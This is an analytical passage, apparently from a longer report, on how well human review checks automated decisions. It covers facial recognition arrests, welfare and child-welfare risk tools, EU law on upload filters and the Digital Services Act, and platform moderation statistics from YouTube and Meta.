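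In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a facial recognition search and a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and the victim had not described a pregnant woman. In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 after a facial recognition search and an identification by the victim, although he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described. In both cases, officers had information that contradicted the match and could have used it before making an arrest. Officers who believe that the search and the victim's identification are two separate checks have little reason to make a third.

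Most of the Americans known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false face recognition match are Black. In 2019 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, many face recognition algorithms produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for White ones. Searching arrest photographs can add to this disparity, because where police have arrested Black residents more often, an innocent Black resident is more likely to be in the database.

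The remedy for false face matches is to require evidence that doesn't depend on the person's appearance. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police may not arrest someone based only on a face match or on a line-up that follows directly from one. Phone location data, a fingerprint or an alibi could contradict the match. A second officer comparing the same two pictures might catch an obvious error but would not supply independent evidence.

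Known wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of facial recognition searches, and defendants do not always learn that the police used the technology, so nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases. They do show that the number of people who confirmed a decision does not measure how well anyone checked it.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal when it developed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for closer investigation. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, the developers left out nationality and gender, chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, and consulted outside experts and welfare recipients. An employee would investigate each selected application, so the model would never refuse anyone by itself.

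The developers nevertheless found that an early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often. They adjusted the weights of the training data, which reduced the disparity in tests. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it.

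Both biases were found by comparing error rates between groups, although human investigators were available throughout. The pilot was also informative because it used new applications, after tests on past cases had suggested that the developers had largely solved the problem.

Abandoning the model did not make the selection fair, because caseworkers still had to decide which applications to investigate, and their choices could also favour some groups. The city had tested the model in detail but had not tested its caseworkers in the same way. It would need to run the same comparisons on their decisions to learn whether they or the model treated applicants more equally.

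### When selection for scrutiny is the unequal treatment

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) points out that an unwarranted child welfare investigation can be intrusive and damaging even if it ends well. Assessments often treat an investigation as a neutral step before the real decision. In Allegheny County, an investigator comes to the family's home, may speak to teachers and relatives, and can recommend that a court take the child away. Across the United States, more than half of all Black children go through an investigation, twice the proportion of White children.

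Rittenhouse and colleagues found that, after the Allegheny tool was introduced, 41% of reports involving a Black child led to an investigation with no removal in the next six months, compared with 36% of reports involving only White children. Some of these families received help they needed, so not all of the investigations were mistakes. When only investigations that confirmed none of the allegations are counted, the shares were 20% and 18%, respectively. These families had already gone through an investigation by the time the investigator reached that conclusion.

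The same sequence occurs in the other cases. The UK benefits claimant waits for her advance while a caseworker checks it, the Dutch parent has to prove every childcare payment, and the man in the line-up becomes a suspect. A human who reviews the case at the last step can prevent further harm, such as a refusal or a conviction, but cannot undo the selection. If the system selects one group more often without good reason, that group bears more of the delay, the suspicion and the risk that someone will find a trivial error.

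Failing to investigate can also be unequal treatment, because an investigation sometimes protects a child. Rittenhouse and colleagues count reports that workers closed without investigating, but where the authorities removed a child within six months. With the tool in use, this happened in 2.7% of reports involving Black children and 1.2% of those involving only White children. Black children were more likely both to face an investigation that led to no removal and to have a serious case missed. Investigating fewer Black families would reduce the first problem but might worsen the second. Removals are an imperfect measure of danger because they reflect the authorities' own judgements, which may also be biased.

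Besides comparing selection rates and sampling the cases that the system lets through, an organisation can make the check itself less harmful. A benefits office could keep paying people while it reviews their files and let them correct small mistakes without a penalty. Both measures would reduce what an innocent person loses by being selected, though neither would equalise selection rates. In the Dutch case, they would probably have protected more families than adding a second reviewer who saw the same unexplained score.

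## How automated content moderation is assessed under free-expression rules

In the benefits and police cases, a system selected people and an employee then decided what to do about them. On large platforms, moderation software often restricts a post first, and a person reviews it later or not at all. European law generally allows this. Its safeguards for freedom of expression mostly concern how accurate the software is, what the platform tells the user, and who handles complaints.

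### From detection to appeal

A platform first has to find posts that may break its rules or the law. Users report some, and software finds others by comparing uploads with a list of banned files or by running a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories. The classifier gives each post a score, and the platform chooses what happens at each score. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which software acts alone on high-confidence cases and sends less certain ones to specialist teams.

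| Stage | What a person can do | What has happened to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Choose what to search for and check the list of banned files | Nothing yet |
| Scoring | Label training examples and test the classifier | Nothing yet |
| Automatic action | Set the threshold in advance | The platform has removed it, put a warning over it or shown it to fewer people |
| Human queue | Read the post and decide | It is online or hidden, depending on the platform's rules |
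| Notice | Explain the decision to the user | The restriction is in force |
| Appeal | Reverse the decision | The restriction normally lasts until someone lifts it |

The threshold for automatic removal determines how many posts a moderator reviews before the platform acts. Suppose a platform automatically removes posts that score at least 0.95, and moderators review those between 0.80 and 0.95. Each day, 30,000 posts fall into this range, and 12% of them are lawful and within the rules. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would save moderators 500 hours a day at one minute per post. It would also remove 3,600 acceptable posts a day that moderators could have kept online.

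Moderators who review the queue never see posts that the classifier misjudges with high confidence. If it has learned to classify a reclaimed slur as hate speech, it may score posts containing the slur at 0.97 and remove them all. Only an appeal or a random check of automatic removals would reveal the mistake.

People can also introduce errors that software then multiplies. In 2022, the Oversight Board, which Meta created and whose rulings on individual posts bind the company, reviewed the removal of a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. Meta had mistakenly added the cartoon to a list of banned images, and its software removed matching posts. Almost all the users who appealed won, but each successful appeal reversed only one removal, and the cartoon stayed on the list until the Board took up the case.

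### The copyright filter case

The main European judgment on automatic filtering is *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2022. It concerns Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive, which makes video-sharing and similar platforms liable when users upload protected works without permission. To avoid liability, a platform must make its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that copyright holders have identified. It must also remove a work quickly after a proper complaint and try to stop anyone uploading it again.

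Poland asked the Court to annul the duties to keep works off platforms, arguing that platforms could comply only by checking every upload with automatic filters, which would block lawful material before anyone saw it. The Court largely accepted this description. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative to automatic tools. The Court also held the EU legislature responsible for the resulting limit on expression, even though private companies would run the filters, so a government cannot avoid free-expression law by requiring companies to do the blocking.

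The Court nevertheless upheld Article 17 because the directive contains enough safeguards:

- Platforms must not block lawful uploads. A filter that "might not distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression.
- Users may upload quotations, criticism, reviews, caricature, parody and pastiche, and platforms must tell them so.
- A platform has to block a work only if the copyright holder has supplied the relevant and necessary information about it.
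- Platforms have no general duty to monitor. Nobody can require them to block material if they would need to make an independent assessment of its content to find it unlawful.
- Users can complain about a wrongful block. The platform must deal with the complaint without undue delay and have a person review it, and users can also go to a dispute body or a court.
- The European Commission must discuss good practice with platforms, copyright holders and users, and issue guidance.

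The first safeguard is stricter than the duty to block. The directive requires platforms to make their "best efforts" to keep infringing works out, but it requires them to achieve a specific result for lawful uploads, which must stay available. Human review comes later, for mistakes that happen despite the other safeguards. A platform therefore cannot justify an indiscriminate filter by promising that staff will correct its errors on appeal.

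The Court of Justice of the EU did not define "adequately" or set a maximum error rate. Even a very accurate filter can block a lot of lawful material. Suppose users upload a million videos, 1% of which infringe copyright, and the filter classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It will block 9,900 infringing videos and 9,900 lawful ones, so half of the blocked videos are lawful. If users complained about one in ten of the wrongly blocked videos and reviewers made no mistakes, 8,910 lawful videos would remain blocked.

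EFF, an American digital rights group, considers the safeguards strong but still expects the threat of liability to make platforms rely on error-prone filters. The judges examined only the directive itself, not any company's filter or any national law that implements it, so evidence is still needed to decide whether a particular filter is good enough.

Quintais (2022), in *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights*, sees potential implications of the judgment for content moderation beyond copyright. The Court's standard would probably be harder to meet for a hate-speech filter than for a music filter. Music software can compare an upload with a recording that the copyright holder supplied, but hate speech has no equivalent reference file, and the same words can be abuse in one post and a quotation in another.

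### Why prior blocking needs stronger safeguards

The European Court of Human Rights allows prior restraints, meaning restrictions imposed before publication, only within a particularly tight legal framework. The Court of Justice of the EU applied this principle to upload filters and added that safeguards matter even more when an automated process causes the restriction.

The approach to filters is stricter partly because other people cannot see what a filter has blocked. When a platform removes a published post, people who have already read it may notice, and they can defend it, copy it or tell a journalist. When a filter blocks a post by mistake, the user may be the only person who knows, and has to persuade the platform before anyone else can see it. Poland also argued that a delay could destroy all the interest and informative value of a lawful upload.

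A filter is also much broader than a removal order, because it examines every upload to find a few unlawful ones. But blocking content before publication can be easier to justify when the first viewing does most of the damage. Known images of child abuse are an example, since software can match them to a list and no context would make them acceptable.

The distinction is less clear when software removes a post two seconds after publication. Legally, this is a later removal, but hardly anyone will have seen the post. An assessor could deal with such cases by recording how long posts were online and how many people saw them.

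### What the Digital Services Act requires

For most other moderation in the EU, the main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. It has no general requirement for a person to approve a removal. Its safeguards start with disclosure:

- **Public reports (Article 15).** Providers must describe the automated tools they use for moderation, what the tools are for, how accurate they are, their possible error rate and any safeguards.
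- **Statements of reasons (Article 17).** A user whose post or account the platform restricts must receive an explanation. It has to cover the facts, the legal ground or rule, any use of automation to find the content or make the decision, and the ways to challenge it. This duty also covers demotion, which makes a post less visible.
- **Complaints (Article 20).** Users of online platforms, apart from those run by small companies, can complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. They can also take the dispute to a certified independent body.

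A reported error rate helps assess over-removal only if it separates acceptable posts that the software removed from bad posts that it missed. Since July 2025, platforms have had to use common templates for their reports, which should make comparison easier, though some data may still be missing. Meta acknowledged in its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (August 2025) that product and process limits sometimes prevented it from giving figures for Facebook alone.

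Article 20(6) contains the Act's clearest requirement for human involvement. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms must not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means" (text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The original removal can therefore be fully automatic as long as a user can challenge it, an arrangement described earlier as automatic action with override.

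The wording is looser than the copyright directive's requirement for human review. A platform might argue that an AI model can draft every answer while one employee supervises thousands of them. The word "solely" raises the same problem here as in Article 22 of the GDPR, and a supervisor who checks almost nothing seems hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose. An assessor should find out how many complaints each employee handles and what happens when the employee and the model disagree.

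#### Extra duties for the largest platforms

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission most recently extended the list of these services in August 2026, adding ChatGPT as a search engine and Reddit and Roblox as platforms.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to freedom of expression and non-discrimination, and to consider how their own moderation systems contribute. Article 35 then requires them to adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) emphasises that companies must pay particular attention to how these measures affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

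The same assessment can therefore count a classifier as both a safeguard and a risk, since it may reduce the risk that threats drive people off a platform but increase the risk that the platform deletes lawful posts. The assessment forms discussed earlier tend to treat safeguards as only lowering risk, whereas the DSA also requires platforms to consider the harm a safeguard may cause. The Oversight Board (2025) has proposed ways to use human rights standards to judge whether such measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

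The largest platforms must also report their moderation staff and the accuracy of their automated tools for each official EU language. This breakdown by language can reveal unequal treatment that an overall accuracy figure would hide. It is less useful for people who post in a nonstandard dialect, or in languages such as Arabic and Romani, which many EU residents speak but which are not official EU languages.

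### What platforms write about their own automation

Google treats automation as both a safeguard and a source of risk. It lists 42 possible harms and estimates the inherent risk of each from its severity and probability. It then reviews its safeguards, which include classifiers and human moderators, to estimate the residual risk. Google concludes that its measures address the highest inherent risks, but on every service it assessed, it found some remaining risk from how automated systems perform across languages, dialects and vernaculars.

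Google's moderators decide whether content flagged by software should be removed, judging nuance, context and slang. Their decisions also train the classifiers, which can correct the software's mistakes, but if moderators misread a dialect, the next classifier may learn to do the same. Google says it frequently measures precision (the share of flagged content that breaks a rule) and recall (the share of rule-breaking content that is found) for both software and human review. These are the right measurements for deciding how much credit reviewers deserve. A single accuracy figure, such as the 91% Google gives for automated decisions on Maps, is less informative because it does not separate wrongful removals from missed violations.

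Google also withholds appeals in some cases, for example from repeat violators or after egregious conduct. If software removed such a user's post by mistake, the user would have to go to a dispute body or a court to get it back.

In its 2025 assessment, Meta acknowledges that it had been removing too much content. According to *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025), Meta responded by reversing some over-enforcement in late 2024 and then loosening its rules in early 2025. The new rules allow more derogatory language, particularly about immigrants and trans people. Meta says it assessed the risks first and adopted suitable safeguards. The change may reduce over-removal, but it could also expose these groups to more abuse and lead some of their members to stop posting. An assessor would need to examine both effects before concluding that the risk to expression had fallen.

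Meta also treats classifiers as a safeguard. According to Bernard, it complains that legal restrictions prevent it from using them to detect harmful content in Facebook Groups. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes additional layers of human review to prevent wrongful removals, with specialists handling sensitive content. As with face matches, the number of checks alone is weak evidence that the review works.

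TikTok's 2026 assessment includes a milder use of automation than removal. The company labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that it was unclear whether this covered all the synthetic videos on the platform. The total also doesn't show how many genuine videos were labelled by mistake. A false label leaves the video online but may lead viewers to dismiss real footage as fake.

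#### Objections from auditors, regulators and civil society

Each of the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditor can reject the company's reasoning. Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI Consulting, disagreed and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An auditor could challenge a platform's claims about human review in the same way, though this dispute was not about automated removal.

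In October 2025, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram made it too difficult to report illegal content, using designs that could confuse or discourage users. It also objected that users appeared unable to add explanations or evidence when they appealed. That restriction could make human review much less useful, because a moderator who sees only the deleted post may not learn that it was a joke or a quotation. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*, an EU official said the case was also about "moderation that has gone too far". Meta denies breaking the law.

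Civil-society groups mostly object that the assessments list safeguards without showing whether they work. ECNL (2026) examined reports on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X from three annual rounds. Each was more than 100 pages long, but they were not specific enough to answer central questions about harm to fundamental rights. The later reports were better structured and easier to read. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which focuses on elections and public debate, also found no substantive change in the second set of reports.

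X has heavily redacted its moderation figures, and none of the platforms that Bernard compared seems fully open about its data and calculations. He concludes that this makes a public audit impossible. Companies may have good reason to keep some details secret, such as exact thresholds, which spammers could use to avoid detection, but that reason does not apply to figures on how often reviewers reverse automatic removals in each language.

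A list of safeguards is not enough, as evidence from child safety shows. Meta and TikTok present parental controls and screen-time tools as important protections for children. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* found that internal documents often put usage below 2% of young users, while the published assessments omitted the data needed to judge these tools. An appeal button could likewise offer little protection if few people use it.

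### The dispute over machines and moderators

Platforms argue that no workforce could read everything people post, and that automation is the only practical way to find harmful material quickly. The judges in the copyright case accepted a version of this argument for upload filters. Google adds that it is hard to provide moderators around the clock for less widely used languages, so software can serve those users faster and more consistently. It also expects large language models to reduce how much disturbing material moderators have to see. This matters because every extra human check of a violent video means another person has to watch it.

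Rights bodies say that a post's meaning often depends on context. In 2021, the Oversight Board ruled on an Instagram post from Brazil that showed breast cancer symptoms. Meta's software had removed it for nudity, although the rules allowed such images for health awareness. The Board saw the mistake as a sign of inadequate human oversight. Satire and reclaimed slurs pose similar problems because words that look abusive may be the point of the joke. The Oversight Board (2025) later argued that freedom of expression should be central to risk assessments under the DSA.

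Software is now much better at interpreting context. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, newer AI models outperformed both the company's existing automation and its human reviewers in one test. A machine may therefore understand satire better than a tired moderator who has 30 seconds and a poor translation. But Meta ran the test itself and wants to use the models, and a single test cannot show how well they handle every language and type of speech.

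The two sides could resolve part of this dispute by measurement. A platform could give the same posts to its software, to moderators working at their normal speed, and to fluent speakers with plenty of time and background information. The fluent speakers' decisions would provide a reasonable standard for judging the software and the moderators in each language and dialect. If moderators made fewer wrongful removals than the software in one dialect but not another, the platform would know where to add moderators. Fluent speakers would still disagree about some satire, so the platform should record their disagreements instead of forcing a single answer.

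Protecting moderators also conflicts less with protecting expression than it appears to. Software can remove exact copies of known abuse videos without anyone watching them again. Human review is more useful for political insults, jokes and quotations, which are often less distressing to view and harder to classify.

### Facial recognition and the chilling effect

On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prosecution over peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about the case. Police found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel and identified him in less than two days, although the posts did not name him. A week after the protest, they arrested him at an underground station. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to give advance notice of a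 demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object".

In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition to identify Glukhin and then to find him. He could not prove this directly because Russian law did not require the police to record such searches. But the authorities gave no other explanation for identifying him so quickly, and he said officers had told him about the cameras.

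The Court found that the protester's arrest and conviction breached his freedom of expression because he had protested peacefully and the authorities had shown no tolerance. It also found that the use of facial recognition breached his right to private life because it was highly intrusive, revealed his political opinions and served to pursue a minor offence. The Court added that using the technology to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect on freedom of expression and assembly.

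The software correctly identified Glukhin as the man in the video. Better checking could have protected the suspects wrongfully arrested in Detroit and New York, but in Glukhin's case, careful officers following the AI Act's two-person rule for face matches would have confirmed the match.

Suppose cameras at a demonstration correctly identify 900 protesters and wrongly identify 20 people who were elsewhere. Officers check every match and discard all 20 mistakes. This helps those 20 people, but the police still have the names of 900 protesters. Someone deciding whether to attend the next demonstration has at least as much reason to stay at home as before the check. Accurate checking may even increase the chilling effect, because people know the police are unlikely to confuse them with someone else.

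Forms such as FRIAct measure likelihood by the probability of error, so they can miss harm that a system causes when it works as intended. An assessor could give a very low likelihood score to an accurate face recognition system with careful reviewers, even though the system would still harm expression.

A person can reduce this harm by deciding beforehand whether the police may search for a face. In a 2020 report that the European Court of Human Rights quotes, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights suggested that an independent, preferably judicial, body should authorise facial recognition at assemblies. The High Commissioner also wanted police to use existing recordings only to identify people suspected of serious crimes. Protesters who trusted these limits would have less to fear from the cameras, but an officer who confirms matches after the search cannot offer the same protection.

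Cocito (2024) notes in *Glukhin v. Russia* that the Court stopped short of finding facial recognition incompatible with fundamental rights, but demanded detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live cameras. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation that intervened in the case, wants a moratorium on all biometric technologies, including facial recognition. It argues in *European Court of Human Rights* that such systems are frequently misused against protesters, journalists and activists. The disagreement is partly about whether people will trust the safeguards, since protesters who distrust them will not feel encouraged to speak.

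The size of the chilling effect is hard to measure. The judges wrote that it "could" occur and did not estimate how many people had stayed at home. Those people leave no arrest record or deleted post, and a smaller crowd may have other causes, such as bad weather or fear of ordinary policing. An assessor could survey likely protesters before and after the police introduce cameras, and compare their answers with those from a similar city without cameras. The results would be uncertain, but better evidence of this harm than the number of false matches that officers catch.

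## What moderation data show about machine removal and human review

In spring 2020, the Covid-19 pandemic kept moderators out of their offices, and some platforms let software remove posts that a person would normally have checked first. The companies did not choose the timing, so their figures from before and after are unusually good evidence of the effect of human review.

### YouTube with fewer reviewers

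YouTube's software usually flags videos, and reviewers then decide whether they break the rules. Every quarter, reviewers find that millions of flagged videos don't break them, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When few reviewers were available during the pandemic, the company could either act on fewer flags and leave more harmful videos online, or let the software remove videos that nobody had checked. It chose the second, knowing that some acceptable videos would also be removed.

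Between April and June 2020, YouTube removed 11,401,696 videos, up from 8,988,500 in the same months of 2019 (Neowin, *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter*, 2020). The company said the 2020 figure was more than twice the previous quarter's total. Removals for suspected violent extremism or possible harm to children more than tripled, because YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy in those categories.

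The number of appeals also doubled, keeping pace with removals. After staff reviewed the appeals, YouTube reinstated 25% of the videos in the first quarter and 50% in the second. This increase is what one would expect if the software was now removing videos that reviewers used to clear.

The reinstatement rate still does not measure over-removal, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. That is at most about 340,000 appeals and 170,000 reinstated videos. If every unappealed removal was correct, about 1.5% of all removals were wrong. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, the error rate was 50%, or 5.7 million videos. The true figure is probably in between, since spammers have little reason to appeal, but YouTube's data are not enough to narrow the range.

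YouTube also withheld strikes from most uploaders when no person had reviewed the removal. Strikes are penalties that can eventually lead to the loss of a channel. Withholding them was fair to uploaders, but it also gave them less reason to appeal a mistake. Facebook had also sent reviewers home and often could not offer appeals during those months, so its appeal numbers fell for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

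The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the missing reviewers, because YouTube made its software remove more content at the same time. Under its old settings, the software would probably have made fewer mistakes. People may also have uploaded different videos during lockdown.

Automatic removal was fast. Of the videos removed that quarter, 44% had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020). This spared viewers a lot of harmful material, but the software could also remove acceptable videos before anyone had seen them. By September, YouTube was planning to give human reviewers a larger role again.

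### Reviewing every flag or only the appeals

A hypothetical filter illustrates why it matters which removals people review. It checks 10 million posts, of which 1% break the rules. It catches 90% of these (90,000 posts) and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (99,000 posts). More than half of its flags are wrong because, as in the earlier copyright example, acceptable posts are far more common than violations.

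The platform removes everything the filter flags. It can then have moderators review every removal or only those that users appeal. In this table, users appeal 5% of removals, whether or not the post broke the rules, and moderators correctly judge 90% of the posts they review.

| | No review | Review on appeal | Review of every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts reviewed | 0 | 9,450 | 189,000 |
| Hours of work at one minute per post | 0 | 158 | 3,150 |
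| Acceptable posts that stay removed | 99,000 | 94,545 | 9,900 |
| Rule-breaking posts online | 10,000 | 10,450 | 19,000 |

Review on appeal corrects fewer than 5% of the wrongful removals. Even perfect moderators would barely raise this share, because they could restore only the 4,950 acceptable posts whose authors appealed. Reviewing every flag corrects 90% of the mistakes, but it takes 20 times as much work and puts 9,000 rule-breaking posts back online. If automation bias made moderators trust the filter so much that they confirmed half of its wrong flags, 49,500 acceptable posts would stay down despite the full review.

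The example also shows that reinstatement rates are hard to interpret, because they vary with who appeals even when the filter makes the same mistakes. When 5% of everyone appeals, moderators reinstate 52% of the posts they review. If only 1% of the rule-breakers appealed, the rate would be 78%, and if 20% of them did, it would be 27%.

### What the EU's records show

Online platforms must explain each restriction to the user in a statement of reasons and send a copy to the European Commission, which collects the statements in a public database. The largest platforms also publish summary reports, and those for the second half of 2025 were the first to follow the common template. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the database with the reports for eight large social media platforms, using 630 million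 statements from that half-year.

The table shows five of the platforms. The figures for precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of violations the software finds) come from the companies' own reports.

| Platform | Automation recorded in the database | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | No decision marked as fully automated | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | No decision marked as fully automated | 97% | 73% |
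| TikTok | 91% of statements fully automated | 98% | 94% |
| Pinterest | 99% found by people, with a partly automated decision | 96% | 93% |
| X | Almost none involve automation | 99.8% | 99% |

The database's automation column mainly reflects how each company fills in the form. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their summary reports, but none of it appears as fully automated in the database. X marks nearly all its decisions as manual, even though it made them almost immediately after people posted. Pinterest reports very high levels of full automation, but its database entries show hardly any. These figures are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the platforms by human involvement.

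The totals in the database and the platforms' reports also differ. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative and under its own rules, but the database has only 170,000. X reported almost 21 million such actions but submitted no statements to the database for them, because it submits statements only about illegal content. The European Commission gave the database and the reports matching categories so that outsiders could check one against the other, and these checks have exposed large mismatches.

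Even a correct total for the whole database would be a poor guide to freedom of expression. According to Kieran Maynard's *EU DSA* dashboard, a few marketplaces dominate the database, with Google Shopping alone delisting hundreds of millions of products in a month. An average across all companies would therefore mostly reflect shopping listings.

#### Error rates that measure different things

Accuracy can be high even when most removals are mistakes. The hypothetical filter classifies 98.9% of all posts correctly because it correctly leaves 9.8 million of them up. Facebook's reported accuracy rounds to 100%, although its software finds only about half of the rule-breaking content.

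In 2020, software was the first to detect 95% of the videos that YouTube removed, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). This figure measures detection, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* explain that a reviewer often makes the decision after the software flags a video. Given the 95% figure, YouTube's reported recall of 0.15% for user content can hardly be recall in the ordinary sense, since that would mean its software misses almost everything.

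For late 2025, Facebook's EU report gives a precision of 96% for automated moderation, while Meta estimated just over 90% for removals on Facebook worldwide by software and people together. Out of 1,000 removals, the first figure implies 40 mistakes and the second almost 100. Both could be right, but a platform will look much safer if it cites only the higher figure.

Appeal figures have similar problems. In June 2020, Google stopped counting appeals against measures other than removal, such as age restrictions, and it has since corrected some reinstatement figures because of software bugs. Meta's restored posts, as defined in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, include those it put back after finding the mistake itself, so dividing restored posts by appeals would make appeals look more successful than they are.

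Independent dispute bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe could provide a better check on the companies' own reviewers, but platforms do not have to follow the centre's decisions. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre is still pushing platforms to disclose consistently whether they have done so, so a decision in a user's favour does not show that the post is back online.

#### Languages and moderators

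Only Facebook and Instagram gave the required accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, which can hide differences between languages. A single figure for Latvia, for instance, combines posts in Latvian and Russian, and the software may be much less accurate in one of them.

Staffing figures are also hard to interpret. Trujillo and colleagues noticed that X listed slightly more English-proficient moderators than total moderators. Even a correct headcount is weak evidence of workload. Ten moderators can properly read 100 Maltese posts each per day, but a team of 500 cannot do the same with 2,000 German posts each. An assessor would need to know how many decisions each moderator makes in each language and how often a second reviewer reverses them.

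### Meta decides to remove less

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company's filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, Meta would act only after someone reported a post. It would also raise the confidence threshold for its software to remove content.

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be wrong, not counting removals made to fight large spam attacks. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta then switched off automated systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several reviews before a removal.

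Raising a filter's threshold can protect as many acceptable posts as having a large team of moderators review its flags. If the hypothetical filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of acceptable posts instead of 1%, it would remove 9,900 of them, the same number as after human review of every flag. But if the filter also caught only 70% of rule-breaking posts at the higher threshold, 30,000 of those posts would stay online, compared with 19,000 after full review.

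Meta's later reports are broadly consistent with such a trade-off. This table gives its estimates for Facebook, except that the first precision figure covers Meta's removals in general. The last column shows the share of all content views that went to violent or graphic posts that broke the rules.

| Period | Removals that were correct | Views of violent and graphic content |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 80–90% | 0.06–0.07% |
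| January–March 2025 | Not published | About 0.09% |
| July–September 2025 | More than 90% | 0.19–0.20% |
| October–December 2025 | About the same, apart from a bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| April–June 2026 | About 91% | 0.20–0.21% |

The share of violent content has roughly tripled, but the increase should not all be attributed to the new policy. Meta attributed the early rise partly to its work on reducing mistakes and partly to people sharing more such content. It attributed the mid-2025 jump largely to changes in reviewer training, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples used to estimate the share. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to real-world events. Nobody outside the company can check how much each cause contributed.

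The fall in mistakes also does not by itself show that moderation became more accurate, because a platform can make fewer mistakes just by removing less. Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. But a platform that went from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 500 removals with 75 would also have halved its mistakes, and 15% of its removals would still be wrong. Facebook did remove much less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reported that it acted on 3.4 million items of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. The precision figures suggest that accuracy improved as well, though probably by much less than 75%.

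For freedom of expression, the number of wrongful removals matters as much as the rate. According to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items from Facebook and 16.2 million from Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. That is over 570,000 a day, but less than 0.1% of everything people posted. A single software fault can affect more posts in a day than a team of careless moderators could. Late in 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls a very brief period.

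#### Who bears the cost of fewer removals

Bullying and harassment rose slightly on Facebook after the change, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. These figures are averages across billions of views, so they might not change even if abuse of a small group, such as trans users, doubled while everyone else's experience stayed the same. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful language, so its estimates no longer include some posts it used to count as violations.

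Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who worked on online harassment, told Fortune (2025) that Meta's new approach to bullying, harassment and self-harm worried him more than the end of its fact-checking programme. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, argues that user reports are generally less reliable than automatic enforcement because people judge posts differently and use the reporting tools inconsistently. Relying on user reports also burdens victims, who have to read the abuse before they can report it.

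EFF welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and noted reports that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. Meta's published figures do not separate users by group, so they do not show whether LGBTQ+ users gain more from fewer wrongful removals than they lose from more abuse.

### From moderators to language models

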